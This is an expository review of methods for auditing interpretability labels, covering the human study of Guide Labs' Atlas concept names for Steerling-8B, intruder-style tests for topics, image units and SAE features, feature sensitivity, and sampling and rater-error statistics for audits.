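| People wrote names before seeing any | A fluent label puts the idea of a theme into their heads | Different people recognise different themes |
| Raters didn't know who wrote each name, and the order was random | They favour or punish machine-written names on principle, or favour the first name on the list | They recognise a machine's style |
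| Each set included distractors | They approve every plausible phrase | They approve names that are too broad |
| Nobody scored a name they had written | They favour their own wording | They favour names similar to their own |

Style is probably a minor problem, at least in length, because the human names averaged 4.1 words and Atlas labels have one to six. Overly broad names are a bigger worry. Both distractors belonged to other concepts, so they tested whether raters noticed the wrong subject. "Gravitational effects" has the right subject for a list of tidal words but is too broad, and a rater asked about "fit" could reasonably give it a 4. The fillers come closest to testing for breadth, and raters scored them low, but there were only eight such ratings, and a generic phrase is much easier to reject than a name that is slightly too broad. A better test would include a deliberately broadened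 version of each label, such as "physics" for the tidal list.

The Atlas and human names were also based on different evidence. Mistral wrote its labels from 50 to 100 tags, which were already short descriptions in plain language, while people had only the lifted words. That favours Mistral, but the human writers had exactly the evidence that the raters later used, which favours the human names. The study shows that the finished labels did well against names people wrote from word lists, but not whether Mistral is better than people at naming when both have the same evidence.

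The 79% is a share of ratings, so it doesn't show how many individual labels were bad. The remaining 21% could be spread thinly over all 34 labels or concentrated in a few that nearly everyone disliked. Madsen and colleagues don't give scores for single concepts, so an auditor can't tell which. They also don't report an agreement coefficient for Phase 2, although they could have calculated one, because all eight raters scored the same 20 concepts.

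### How certain is the advantage?

The 1,025 ratings are not independent pieces of evidence. A lenient rater raises every score in a set, and a muddled word list lowers the scores of good and bad names alike. Madsen and colleagues therefore used an ordinal mixed model. It is "ordinal" because it uses only the order of the five scores and doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. It is "mixed" because it estimates the effect of each type of name while allowing for variation among raters, concepts, individual names and the contexts in which people scored them. The probability that a rating *y* is at most *k* is

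*P*(*y* ≤ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(η − τ<sub>k</sub>))

Here τ<sub>k</sub> is the boundary between score *k* and the next score up, and η is the name's expected appeal to this rater. A higher η makes low scores less likely. Human names are the baseline, and the model adds a constant to η if the name comes from Atlas.

In the fitted model, this constant corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.38. For any boundary on the rating scale, an Atlas label's odds of scoring above it are 2.38 times those of a human name. For example, if a human name has a 63% chance of a 4 or 5, its odds are about 1.7 to 1. The Atlas label's odds are then about 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, which is close to the 79% in the raters' actual scores.

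If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true odds ratio lies between 1.23 and 4.01 (the 95% credible interval). In the same example, the Atlas label's chance of being rated 4 or 5 could be anywhere from 68% to 87%. Madsen and colleagues put the probability that Atlas labels have any advantage at 0.99. It is therefore fairly certain that Atlas labels have an advantage for concepts like these, but it could be small.

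Simpler analyses also favor the Atlas labels, with narrower intervals. A mixed model that treats the scores as ordinary numbers gives Atlas labels an advantage of 0.47 points, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.65. Across 402 pairings of an Atlas label with a human name, the probability that the Atlas label scored higher was 0.62 (interval 0.58 to 0.66). The ordinal model's interval may be wider because it accounts for chance variation in the quality of individual names. With only 34 Atlas labels in the data, a few unusually good ones could raise the average.

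Madsen and colleagues also simulated new ratings from their fitted model to check whether the study was large enough. They report that about 20 fully rated concepts would give a more than 99% chance of detecting the advantage they had observed. This is weak reassurance, because a study that has found a clear effect will usually look large enough to find that effect. It would be more useful to know whether the study could have detected a smaller one. A rough calculation from the width of the ordinal interval, at the usual 5% significance threshold, gives about an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.38 and only about a 10% chance for an odds ratio of 1.23. The published simulation may have used a less demanding test.

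Madsen and colleagues also tested whether a language model produces attractive names whatever the evidence. If it did, they argue, its advantage should not depend much on how coherent the word list is. The advantage was 0.22 points for the least coherent lists, 0.54 for the middle group and 0.52 for the most coherent. Atlas labels and human names both scored higher when people in Phase 1 had found the list more coherent (correlations of 0.46 and 0.42, respectively).

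This is to be expected if the labels describe real patterns in the words. But raters may also mark every name down when a list is muddled, which would shrink the gap between good and bad names. It isn't possible to tell from the numbers which explanation is right, especially with at most about a dozen concepts per group on average. Atlas labels also kept a small lead even on the lists that people found least coherent.

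Phase 2 covered 34 of 33,732 concepts, or 0.1% of the library. Its coverage was narrower than that figure suggests, because the 20 concepts with all eight raters account for 160 of the 205 sets. Madsen and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 34 from the original 100. They acknowledge that the study validates their labelling method rather than each label, and that later users may need to audit particular subjects or concepts.

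### A good name for a word list may not describe the model

The study tested only the concepts' short names, not their one-sentence descriptions or the variables behind them. The lifted words come from text to which Guide Labs' pipeline had assigned the concept. Nothing in the word lists came from Steerling-8B, so the ratings did not depend on the model.

The study can't establish what the paper calls "interpretation", which requires each description to state accurately what the model's variable encodes, even though the paper presents the study as its test of that condition. The sports variable that also carries information about gender would pass easily, because its word list would be full of sports terms that fit the name "sports". The study does support a prerequisite, that many of the names mean something to people before training attaches them to variables.

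A separate measure, called known concept alignment, does examine the trained model. Each concept has its own direction inside Steerling-8B, and this direction makes some output tokens more likely. An LLM judge reads the tokens the direction promotes most, along with the concept's label and description, and rates the match from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.73 after the first stage of training and 3.81 after the last. The measure covers the concept's effect on output tokens but not which inputs activate the concept.

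### The model that wrote the names also judged them

The judge for known concept alignment is again Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct. The same model wrote the original tags, filtered the clusters, named them, and rated how relevant tags and concepts were to chunks of text. If Mistral tends to interpret a word unusually, it could write a label based on that interpretation and later approve the label for the same reason. The judge's instructions also describe each label as "human-assigned", although a language model wrote nearly all of them. It is unknown whether this wording made the judge more likely to approve labels, but changing it would be an easy test.

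Madsen and colleagues write that an LLM judge cannot settle whether concepts are meaningful to people, but they argue that the human study supports using one as a scalable proxy in known concept alignment. They reason that because people recognised structure in the words and endorsed the Atlas labels, researchers can now use a judge to ask the same kind of question about many more concepts. However, they report no LLM ratings of the Phase 2 names, so the study does not show whether the judge agrees with people. The judge might give high scores to the labels and the distractors alike, even if people agree with the labels. Guide Labs could easily check this by giving the judge the same sets of names and word lists.

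The only reported comparison between people and the judge is from a different task, where both rated whether a tag or concept was present in a text. Human annotators scored samples of 50 chunks. Madsen and colleagues say the human ratings "track" the judge's but are about 0.4 points higher, and conclude that the judge is, if anything, conservative. They don't report a correlation, a chance-corrected coefficient, or how often the judge and a person gave the same item the same score.

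A difference between averages doesn't show whether a judge agrees with a person on individual items. Suppose a person scores five items 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3. One judge gives them 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2, and another gives 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. Both judges average 0.4 points below the person, but the second ranks the items almost in reverse. With 10 to 15 tags per chunk, 50 chunks should yield several hundred item-by-item comparisons, so Guide Labs probably has the data to show which of these two judges its own resembles.

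The threshold for relevance is also low. Guide Labs counts a score of 2 or more as a success, and the judge's instructions define 2 as a weak or tangential connection, possibly only a surface-level mention. By this standard, 98% of the concept assignments in the library's second stage succeeded, with an average score of 3.50. In the earlier post, Monson and colleagues reported a success rate of about 97% when they compared predicted concepts with "human ratings" across 2.3 million chunks. People can hardly have rated that many, and Madsen and colleagues attribute the scores to the LLM judge for the corresponding test in the later paper, which used a different set of chunks.

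*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) also uses a Mistral model to name clusters, based on their most frequent tokens, four sentence contexts and the predicted next tokens. But it uses the names more cautiously, treating them as "hypotheses for inspection" and leaving them out of both finding the clusters and scoring the discovery method. A bad name misleads readers about that cluster and distorts the summaries that sort concepts by type, but it does not change the main results. The labels matter more in Atlas because they are part of what the alignment judge scores, and users of Steerling-8B read them when the model attributes an answer to a concept.

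### Who were the raters?

The study reports the number of raters but not who they were, how Guide Labs recruited them, whether it paid them or what subjects they knew. Madsen and colleagues concede that some annotators may have lacked the expertise that some concepts require. This could have lowered the coherence ratings for technical lists and weakened the human names that competed with the Atlas labels.

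The raters' backgrounds would matter most if the raters worked at Guide Labs. Colleagues who had seen many Atlas labels might recognise the labels' style, which would make the blinding less effective than it seems. According to the paper's credits, Nathaniel Monson designed both the concept library and the human study of it. This is common in research and doesn't suggest that anyone influenced the scores. With the raters' backgrounds and individual ratings, outsiders could judge how much these connections matter.

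## Can people tell what belongs to a feature when no label is given?

When a rater rejects a label, the problem may be the label or the feature. The invented refusal feature, for example, is easy to understand even though its label, "formal business correspondence", is wrong. Some studies avoid this confusion by giving raters no label. They show people several examples that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and count how often people find the odd one out. In the main study of this kind on SAE features, people succeeded on 65% of items, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and the features they found easy were mostly easy for the best language models too. However, the raters were the study's authors, and the test barely checks for texts that should activate a feature but don't.

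### Finding the odd word out

The idea comes from topic models, an older technique that sorts documents into themes, or topics. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and researchers usually assumed that these lists meant something to readers. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested this assumption in *Reading Tea Leaves* with a task called word intrusion. They took a topic's five most probable words, added an "intruder" that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, shuffled the six, and asked people to find the intruder. Most people quickly pick "apple" out of dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. If the five topic words have nothing in common, people can only guess, with a one in six chance of being right.

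Eight paid online workers answered each item, and a topic's score was the share who found the intruder. Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The kind that generally predicted unseen documents best did worst in the human test, so a good statistical fit did not make the topics readable.

One topic included the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic. At most one of the eight can have found the real intruder, so the topic scored close to zero even though the workers almost all agreed. The low score was fair, because "taxis" didn't belong with the other words. But since raters can agree and still score low, an audit should report both accuracy and human-human agreement.

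Chang and colleagues also tested the link between topics and documents. Workers read a document's title and opening sentences and chose which of four topics did not belong. A test like this could catch errors like the one in Atlas, where the concept "Divine Feminine Figures" didn't fit one of its passages.

### Choosing between two images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) devised a similar task for image networks in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants see up to nine images that strongly activate one unit of the network and up to nine that activate it least. They also see two new images and choose the one they think activates the unit more strongly. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

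In the first experiment, ten participants were right 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit. Without references, they were close to chance. A second experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between lay people and people who knew the technique. This suggests that audits could recruit raters without special training, at least for images.

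Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how well people could do at best, so they also chose extreme cases for the two new images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran the task on a much larger scale in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 online workers, covering 767 units in nine networks. About 76,000 passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Neither larger networks nor more training data made units easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet, a network almost ten years old at the time.

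A slightly harder version of the task, run on two of the networks, kept the same references but took the new images from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it fell close to chance. Units that were easy in the original task were not necessarily easy in this one. The 80% figure therefore measures only how well people understand a unit's most extreme images.

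Human testing at this scale is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program trained to match human judgements of how alike two images are. For each new image *q*, they calculate

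Δ(*q*) = (mean similarity to the strongly activating references) − (mean similarity to the weakly activating references)

If *q*⁺ is the image that really activates the unit more and *q*⁻ is the other, the predicted probability of a correct answer is

*p* = σ(α[Δ(*q*⁺) − Δ(*q*⁻)])

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how quickly a difference in similarity becomes confidence. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of *p* over 20 such choices.

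Across units, this score correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy, close to the maximum of 0.82 that Zimmermann and colleagues estimate was possible. They call this maximum the noise ceiling, and it exists because each unit's human score rests on about 30 answers, which vary randomly. They also used the score to make predictions about units nobody had tested. They chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks, and 236 new participants found the first group easier than random units and the second group harder. Because the score needs no human answers, they could compute it for more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks that classified images better tended to have less interpretable units (a correlation of −0.54).

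DreamSim only compares how images look, yet it predicts human accuracy about as well as the data allow. The task may therefore mostly measure whether the images that most strongly activate a unit resemble each other. A participant could do well by matching appearances without being able to say what the unit detects.

### One intruder item, step by step

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) adapted the odd-one-out task to SAE features. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can intuitively tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if no short phrase captures the difference. They tested features from four SAEs, each trained on a different layer of SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model.

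The invented refusal feature from the first section can show how they build an item:

1. They sort the excerpts that activate the feature by strength, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles), and pick one decile at random.
2. They draw four excerpts of 32 tokens from that decile and mark the tokens on which the feature activates.
3. They draw an intruder from excerpts that activate other features but not this one. In the intruder they mark random tokens, as many as the other four excerpts have on average.
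4. They shuffle the five excerpts and ask the rater which one is the intruder.

Shortened, the item might look like this, with the marked words in bold:

1. After careful review, we **regret** that your claim falls outside the policy.
2. The committee was **unable to offer** you a place on this year's course.
3. The **midfielder** left the pitch after **an** hour with a knee injury.
4. We had many strong applicants and **regret** that we can't take yours further.
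5. The bank is **unable to offer** you a loan at this time.

The answer is 3, and a rater who guesses has a 20% chance of picking it. Raters see no label, so a bad label can't lower the score.

But a rater who thinks the theme is "formal letters" will also answer 3, because randomly drawn intruders are a weak test of how broad the theme is, just as random excerpts are in detection scoring. High accuracy is therefore good evidence that the excerpts have a recognisable theme, but not that raters would agree on what it is.

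Raters could also sometimes find the intruder from the pattern of marks alone, because "unable to offer" is a run of adjacent words, while random marks are usually scattered. Chen found this kind of cue in stored fuzzing runs. Paulo and Belrose could check for it by replacing every word with a blank and keeping the marks.

### How people and language models did

Paulo and Belrose did the human ratings themselves. In the main comparison, 56 features received about 10 to 20 human answers each, though some received as few as eight. A person who sees several items for one feature may remember its theme, whereas a language model has no memory of earlier items. To limit this difference, they mixed the features so that items for the same feature rarely appeared in a row, and they hid the decile.

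People found the intruder in 65% of items on average, and in 78% when the excerpts came from the highest deciles. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Scores for individual features are imprecise because each is based on so few answers. A rater who guesses on 15 items has about a 16% chance of getting at least five right, which would put a meaningless feature above 30%.

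Paulo and Belrose gave the same task to five language models and calculated each model's accuracy on each feature. The table shows how these accuracies correlated with human accuracy across the 56 features.

| Language model | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |

For Claude, the rank correlation was almost the same, at 0.85. With 56 features, the 95% interval around 0.84 runs from about 0.74 to 0.90, so the top two or three models are hard to separate. Claude's accuracies correlated even more strongly with QwQ's, at 0.91. Each model answered about 100 items per feature, so chance affects its scores less than the human scores. This may explain the higher correlation even if language models don't share a way of reading that people lack.

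Scores that depend on a label correlated less closely with human accuracy, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. This is consistent with bad labels lowering the scores of good features, although part of the gap could arise because fuzzing and detection are different tasks.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a text version of the image-similarity approach. They used a small embedding model to check whether activating excerpts lay closer to one another than to other text. The resulting scores correlated with human accuracy at only 0.48, far below DreamSim's 0.80 for images, so this method is a poor substitute for human readers. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the model was too small and that it embedded the whole excerpt, when the feature often depends on a few marked tokens.

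The comparison between people used a smaller set of 40 features, with only three to five items each. The two human labellers' accuracies correlated at 0.87. Claude's accuracy correlated about as strongly with one labeller's (0.86) but less strongly with the other's (0.69). With 40 features, the 95% interval around 0.69 is wide, from about 0.48 to 0.82.

The correlation of 0.87 is surprisingly high for so few items. If one person finds three of four intruders and the other finds all four, their accuracies differ by 25 points, which can happen by luck. If the two people were equally good, answered different items, and faced features that varied about as much as the 56 in the main comparison, a rough calculation puts the correlation between their accuracies at only about 0.5. They probably answered the same items, or else the intruders were very easy or nearly impossible to find for most of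 the 40 features. Paulo and Belrose don't say which, and it affects how far 0.87 can serve as a standard for Claude.

### The same accuracy from different mistakes

All these correlations compare raters' accuracy on each feature, so they don't show whether two raters gave the same answers. In this invented example, a person and a language model each answer ten items on three features.

| Feature | Person's correct answers | Model's correct answers | Items both got right or both got wrong |
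|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 (missed item 1) | 9 (missed item 2) | 8 |
| B | 6 (missed items 1–4) | 6 (missed items 5–8) | 2 |
| C | 3 (items 1–3) | 3 (items 4–6) | 4 |

The two sets of accuracies are identical, so they correlate at 1. But the person and the model were both right or both wrong on only 14 of 30 items, or 47%. Since each was right 60% of the time, chance would give 52% agreement, and Cohen's kappa is −0.11. The example is deliberately extreme, and in practice some items are hard for everybody. Still, a published correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a wide range of agreement on single items.

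Knowing which items each rater got right doesn't show whether two raters who both missed the intruder picked the same wrong excerpt. A shared wrong choice can reveal a flaw in the feature, as "taxis" did for the topic, while scattered wrong choices look like guessing. Calculating kappa from the excerpt each rater chose would capture this difference.

A correlation also doesn't reflect the overall level of the scores. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracies correlated with the human ones at 0.64, even though it found the intruder only 27% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its scores would have made most features look close to meaningless.

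Claude was also less accurate than people on most features, but by a smaller margin. Paulo and Belrose welcome this as a sign that language models aren't succeeding by using convoluted patterns that people can't see. That is a reasonable reading of the overall tendency, though a few features could be exceptions.

To rank features or compare two SAEs, an auditor needs only the accuracy for each feature, and correlation is a fair summary. If the model will be used to flag individual excerpts that don't fit, the auditor needs agreement on each item, which Paulo and Belrose could probably calculate from their stored answers.

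### Themes that change as activation weakens

Paulo and Belrose draw excerpts from all ten deciles, so their test covers weak activations better than the usual practice of showing only the strongest examples. Accuracy on the weakest excerpts was up to 20 points lower but still well above chance, and it stayed above 75% for the most interpretable features. Each feature received only 10 to 20 human answers, or one or two per decile, so the human results on weak activations are informative only when pooled over many features.

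The four activating excerpts in an item also come from the same decile, so the test can miss a change of theme between deciles. Suppose the refusal feature responded to refusals when strongly active and to any formal letter when weakly active. Raters could solve both kinds of item, and the feature's average score would be high even though no single concept described it.

Paulo and Belrose separately tested whether a feature's theme changes with activation strength. They gave Llama 3.1 70B five excerpts that all activated the feature and asked it to pick the one from a different decile of strength. If the theme stayed the same at every strength, the model should have been right about 20% of the time. It was right 51% of the time with four excerpts from the top decile and one from the bottom, but only about 13% of the time, below chance, with the proportions reversed. They conclude that most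 of these features can't be simple on-off detectors of one concept. People did not take this test, so we don't know whether they would notice the same differences.

### Texts that should activate the feature but don't

In an intruder item, every excerpt that is supposed to belong already activates the feature. Raters could therefore get every item right even if the refusal feature activated on letters with "regret" but not on those with "unfortunately". A refusal that did not activate the feature could appear only as an intruder. That would happen rarely, and a rater who correctly recognized it as a refusal, and so did not pick it, would be marked wrong.

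In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those known to activate it. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating excerpts, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature. As with intruder items, they used no label. In early trials, adding an automatically written description to the prompt had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They think this is because some descriptions were too general.

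Sensitivity matters if people rely on a feature to detect something. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests. The texts that activate it might all be harmful requests, and it would score well on an intruder test, but it could still miss half of the harmful requests a model receives.

They applied the measure to an SAE with about a million features, trained on the open model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer. The interpretability scores came from a label-based test, so it isn't known how many of the 82 would pass an intruder test. Many probably would, because neither test checks for texts that a feature misses.

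A low result could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written unsuitable texts, so Tian and colleagues had people check them. Raters read several activating excerpts and one further text, then judged how closely that text resembled the excerpts without knowing where it came from.

| Source of the further text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newly written, failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable", one text "unrelated" |
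| Real excerpt that activates the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The raters clearly noticed texts that didn't belong, and they found the failed texts almost as fitting as the real ones. That supports the measure, although 24 real excerpts are too few for a precise comparison. The raters included at least one of the authors, and the paper gives no figure for agreement between raters.

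When a text looks right to people but does not activate the feature, the feature may detect the concept unreliably, or it may respond to something narrower that neither the raters nor GPT-4.1-mini noticed, such as a refusal that follows a greeting. Either way, the auditor has in mind a concept that covers more than the feature does. Three of the eight highly interpretable features with a sensitivity of zero may instead have failed because the new texts opened with the key words, leaving no earlier context for the feature to respond to.

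Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" fails to activate on algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature activates instead.

The true averages are probably lower, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and features that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. These filters removed 51% of features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the million-feature SAEs.

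## How many concepts, inputs and raters does an audit need?

An audit draws concepts from a library, shows raters inputs for each concept, and collects one or more ratings for each input. The cost is roughly proportional to the product of these three numbers, so adding a second rater for every input costs about as much as doubling the number of concepts. A random sample of 100 concepts gives a rough failure rate but can't show that failures are rare. Which inputs the raters see matters more than how many they see. The right number of raters depends on how often they make mistakes, and in the main study of this question, crowd workers were wrong about 23% of the time.

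### What 100 concepts can rule out

If auditors check 100 randomly drawn concepts and find no bad labels, up to about 3% of the library's labels could still be bad, at the usual 95% confidence level. When a share *p* of the labels are bad, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>, which is 5% when *p* is 2.95%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of concepts checked, so lowering it to 0.3% requires checking about 1,000 concepts and finding no bad labels. The size of the library hardly affects the percentage, but 3% of the 33,732 concepts in Atlas would be about 1,000 bad labels.

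This calculation assumes that raters notice every bad label in the sample. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to about 6%. Audits that find failures are also imprecise. Finding 20 bad labels in 100 implies a failure rate between 13% and 29%.

A simple random sample may contain very few concepts of a kind that matters. Stratified sampling divides the library into groups, called strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's failure rate by the group's share of the library:

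*p̂* = Σ<sub>h</sub> *W*<sub>h</sub>*p̂*<sub>h</sub>

Here *W*<sub>h</sub> is the share of the library in group *h*, and *p̂*<sub>h</sub> is the failure rate in that group's sample. Suppose a hypothetical library has 90% everyday concepts and 10% technical ones. Auditors check 50 of each and find 5 bad everyday labels and 25 bad technical ones. The raw failure rate is 30%, but the weighted rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%.

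With 50 technical concepts, the auditors know the failure rate in that group to within about 14 percentage points. A simple random sample of 100 would contain about ten technical concepts, and the margin would be about 31 points. Including 50 technical concepts slightly widens the margin for the whole library, from about 6.8 points to 7.6. Auditors can learn little from a very small group alone. If all ten concepts from one of the subject branches in the Guide Labs sample had passed, the branch's failure rate could still have been 26%.

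*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* evaluates two groups of features for each SAE, the 100 whose removal damages the model most and a random 100 of the active features, and reports the results separately. This split would suit a human audit well, since mislabeling an influential feature probably does more harm than mislabeling one that hardly affects the output.

An audit sample cannot represent concepts that the auditors had no chance of drawing. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) notes that the choice of text collection determines which features a pipeline can score, and describes the resulting bias as small in its own case. The bias can be large elsewhere. The filters that Tian and colleagues used removed up to 79% of an SAE's features, and a perfect result on the rest would reveal nothing about the removed ones.

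### Why the strongest activations are not enough

In the usual human check, raters see the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and judge whether the label describes them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this measures only recall, the probability that the concept is present when the unit is active. It does not measure precision, the probability that the unit is active when the concept is present.

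Their example is a unit that activates on pets. Given pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it activates on the first three. The last column shows the number of pictures where the concept is present and the unit is active, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
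| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raters who see only the three pet pictures will approve "animal" as readily as "pet". Precision has the opposite weakness, because "dog" and "cat" get perfect scores despite being too narrow. Only the overlap is higher for "pet" than for "animal", "dog" and "cat".

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. One randomly deletes half of a correct concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds labels to make it too broad. As a minimum requirement, a sound score should fall both times. Of the 18 scores they tried, only five passed both: correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap measure above, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

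The strongest inputs can also suggest a pattern that means little for the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated parts of the language model BERT. Annotators found a pattern for 80% of 25 individual coordinates (the counterpart of single neurons), 82% of 33 random directions, and only 14% of 29 random sets of sentences. The patterns were therefore real properties of the sentences, but finding one didn't distinguish a coordinate from a random direction. The patterns also depended on the texts, and one coordinate had three confident and incompatible descriptions in three text collections. An audit could include random directions as controls to check whether raters approve real features more often.

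If a feature has one dominant theme and a weaker second one, labels based on its top examples almost always miss the second, according to *Circuit Insights* (2025). Stratifying the inputs as well partly remedies this. Kim and colleagues divide a feature's activating examples into four groups by strength and take five from each. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also samples from four strength groups, and includes as many as 50 random inactive examples when it tests a label.

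If a feature is rare, it is hard to estimate a label's precision from random inactive examples. The label "formal business correspondence" from the opening example fitted 48 of 50 rejection letters and 1 of 50 random excerpts, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.97. Suppose the feature activates on one excerpt in 1,000. In a million excerpts, the label would then fit about 960 of the 1,000 that activate the feature and about 20,000 of the rest, so its precision would be under 5%. The true precision could be from about 1% to 65%, because the estimate depends on a single match among 50 random excerpts.

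### Choosing inputs for a rare concept

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, in *Beyond Top Activations*, set out to measure the whole relationship between a label and a unit with crowd workers. They posted a first version in June 2025 and published the final one at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2026, with considerably different numbers. Their units are neurons in image networks, and their score is the correlation between activation and the presence of the concept:

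ρ = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *ā*<sub>i</sub>*c̄*<sub>i</sub>

*N* is the number of images. For each image *i*, *a*<sub>i</sub> is the neuron's activation and *c*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The bars mean that both are standardised by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The activations cost almost nothing to compute, but people have to supply *c*. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that labelling all 50,000 images in the dataset for one neuron and one label would cost about $600.

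A small random sample doesn't work for rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images and the neuron activates equally on exactly those 50, so the correlation is 1. The product *ā*<sub>i</sub>*c̄*<sub>i</sub> is 999 for each of those 50 images and 0.001 for every other image, so the 50 supply 99.9% of the total. But a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing none of them. Every *c*<sub>i</sub> in the sample is then 0, and the correlation can't be calculated.

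Importance sampling deliberately draws the informative images more often, then corrects for having done so. If *h*<sub>i</sub> stands for the product *ā*<sub>i</sub>*c̄*<sub>i</sub> and image *i* has probability *q*<sub>i</sub> of being drawn, each drawn product gets the weight (1/*N*)/*q*<sub>i</sub>. The expected value of a weighted draw is

Σ<sub>i</sub> *q*<sub>i</sub> · *h*<sub>i</sub>/(*Nq*<sub>i</sub>) = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *h*<sub>i</sub> = ρ

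so the estimate is right on average whatever the probabilities are, provided every image that contributes has some chance of being drawn. The probabilities affect only how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. The variance of a single weighted draw is

Σ<sub>i</sub> *h*<sub>i</sub>²/(*N*²*q*<sub>i</sub>) − ρ²

Only the first term depends on the probabilities. By Jensen's inequality, it can't be smaller than ((1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> |*h*<sub>i</sub>|)², and it reaches that minimum when |*h*<sub>i</sub>|/*q*<sub>i</sub> is the same for every image. The best probabilities are therefore proportional to |*ā*<sub>i</sub>*c̄*<sub>i</sub>|.

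This rule can also select images that show the concept but don't activate the neuron. In the example, such an image would have a product of about −1 and be a thousand times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary image, so raters would see some of the cases that top-activation studies miss.

The rule requires *c*, which the study is meant to determine, so *Beyond Top Activations* replaces it with an estimate from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. The final sampling probabilities are a mix of 80% SigLIP-based and 20% uniform. The uniform part gives every image a chance of being sampled and keeps any weight from exceeding 5.

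If SigLIP were perfect in the example above, about 144 of the 180 draws would be images with the concept, with some repeats, and 36 would be images without it. Each draw with the concept would have a weight of about 1/800, and each draw without it a weight of about 5. The 144 draws would together count as 0.18 of an image, which is the average number of images with the concept in a uniform sample of 180. Raters would see plenty of examples of the concept, and the weights would keep it from looking more common than it is.

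In the published tests, guided sampling matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about one-thirteenth as many images. The first version reported a saving of about 30 times. Another variant needs no second model and draws images according to the square of their standardised activation. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that this variant does much better than uniform sampling, but less well than the SigLIP version. It may be the easiest to use for SAE features, because auditors already have their activations.

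### Combining the ratings of careless raters

Oikarinen and colleagues measured how often crowd workers make mistakes by having nine workers rate each of 600 images per neuron, for ten neurons, and comparing the answers with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The workers were wrong about 23% of the time, although the paper's first version had reported 13%. All the workers had more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, but they spent only about one second on each image.

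Errors at this rate greatly lower the score for a rare concept. If 10 of 1,000 random images show the concept, such a rater would mark it as present in about 8 of those 10 and about 228 of the other 990. If a neuron is on exactly when the concept is present, a perfect label would then score a correlation of 0.13 instead of 1.

Several ratings of the same image help, but a majority vote ignores how common the concept is. The published method uses Bayes' rule instead. If a rater errs with probability η, and *k* of *m* raters say yes, the odds that the concept is present are

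odds after the ratings = odds before × ((1 − η)/η)<sup>2*k* − *m*</sup>

Each "yes" cancels one "no". The odds before the ratings come from the prior, the probability given to the concept before anyone looks at the image.

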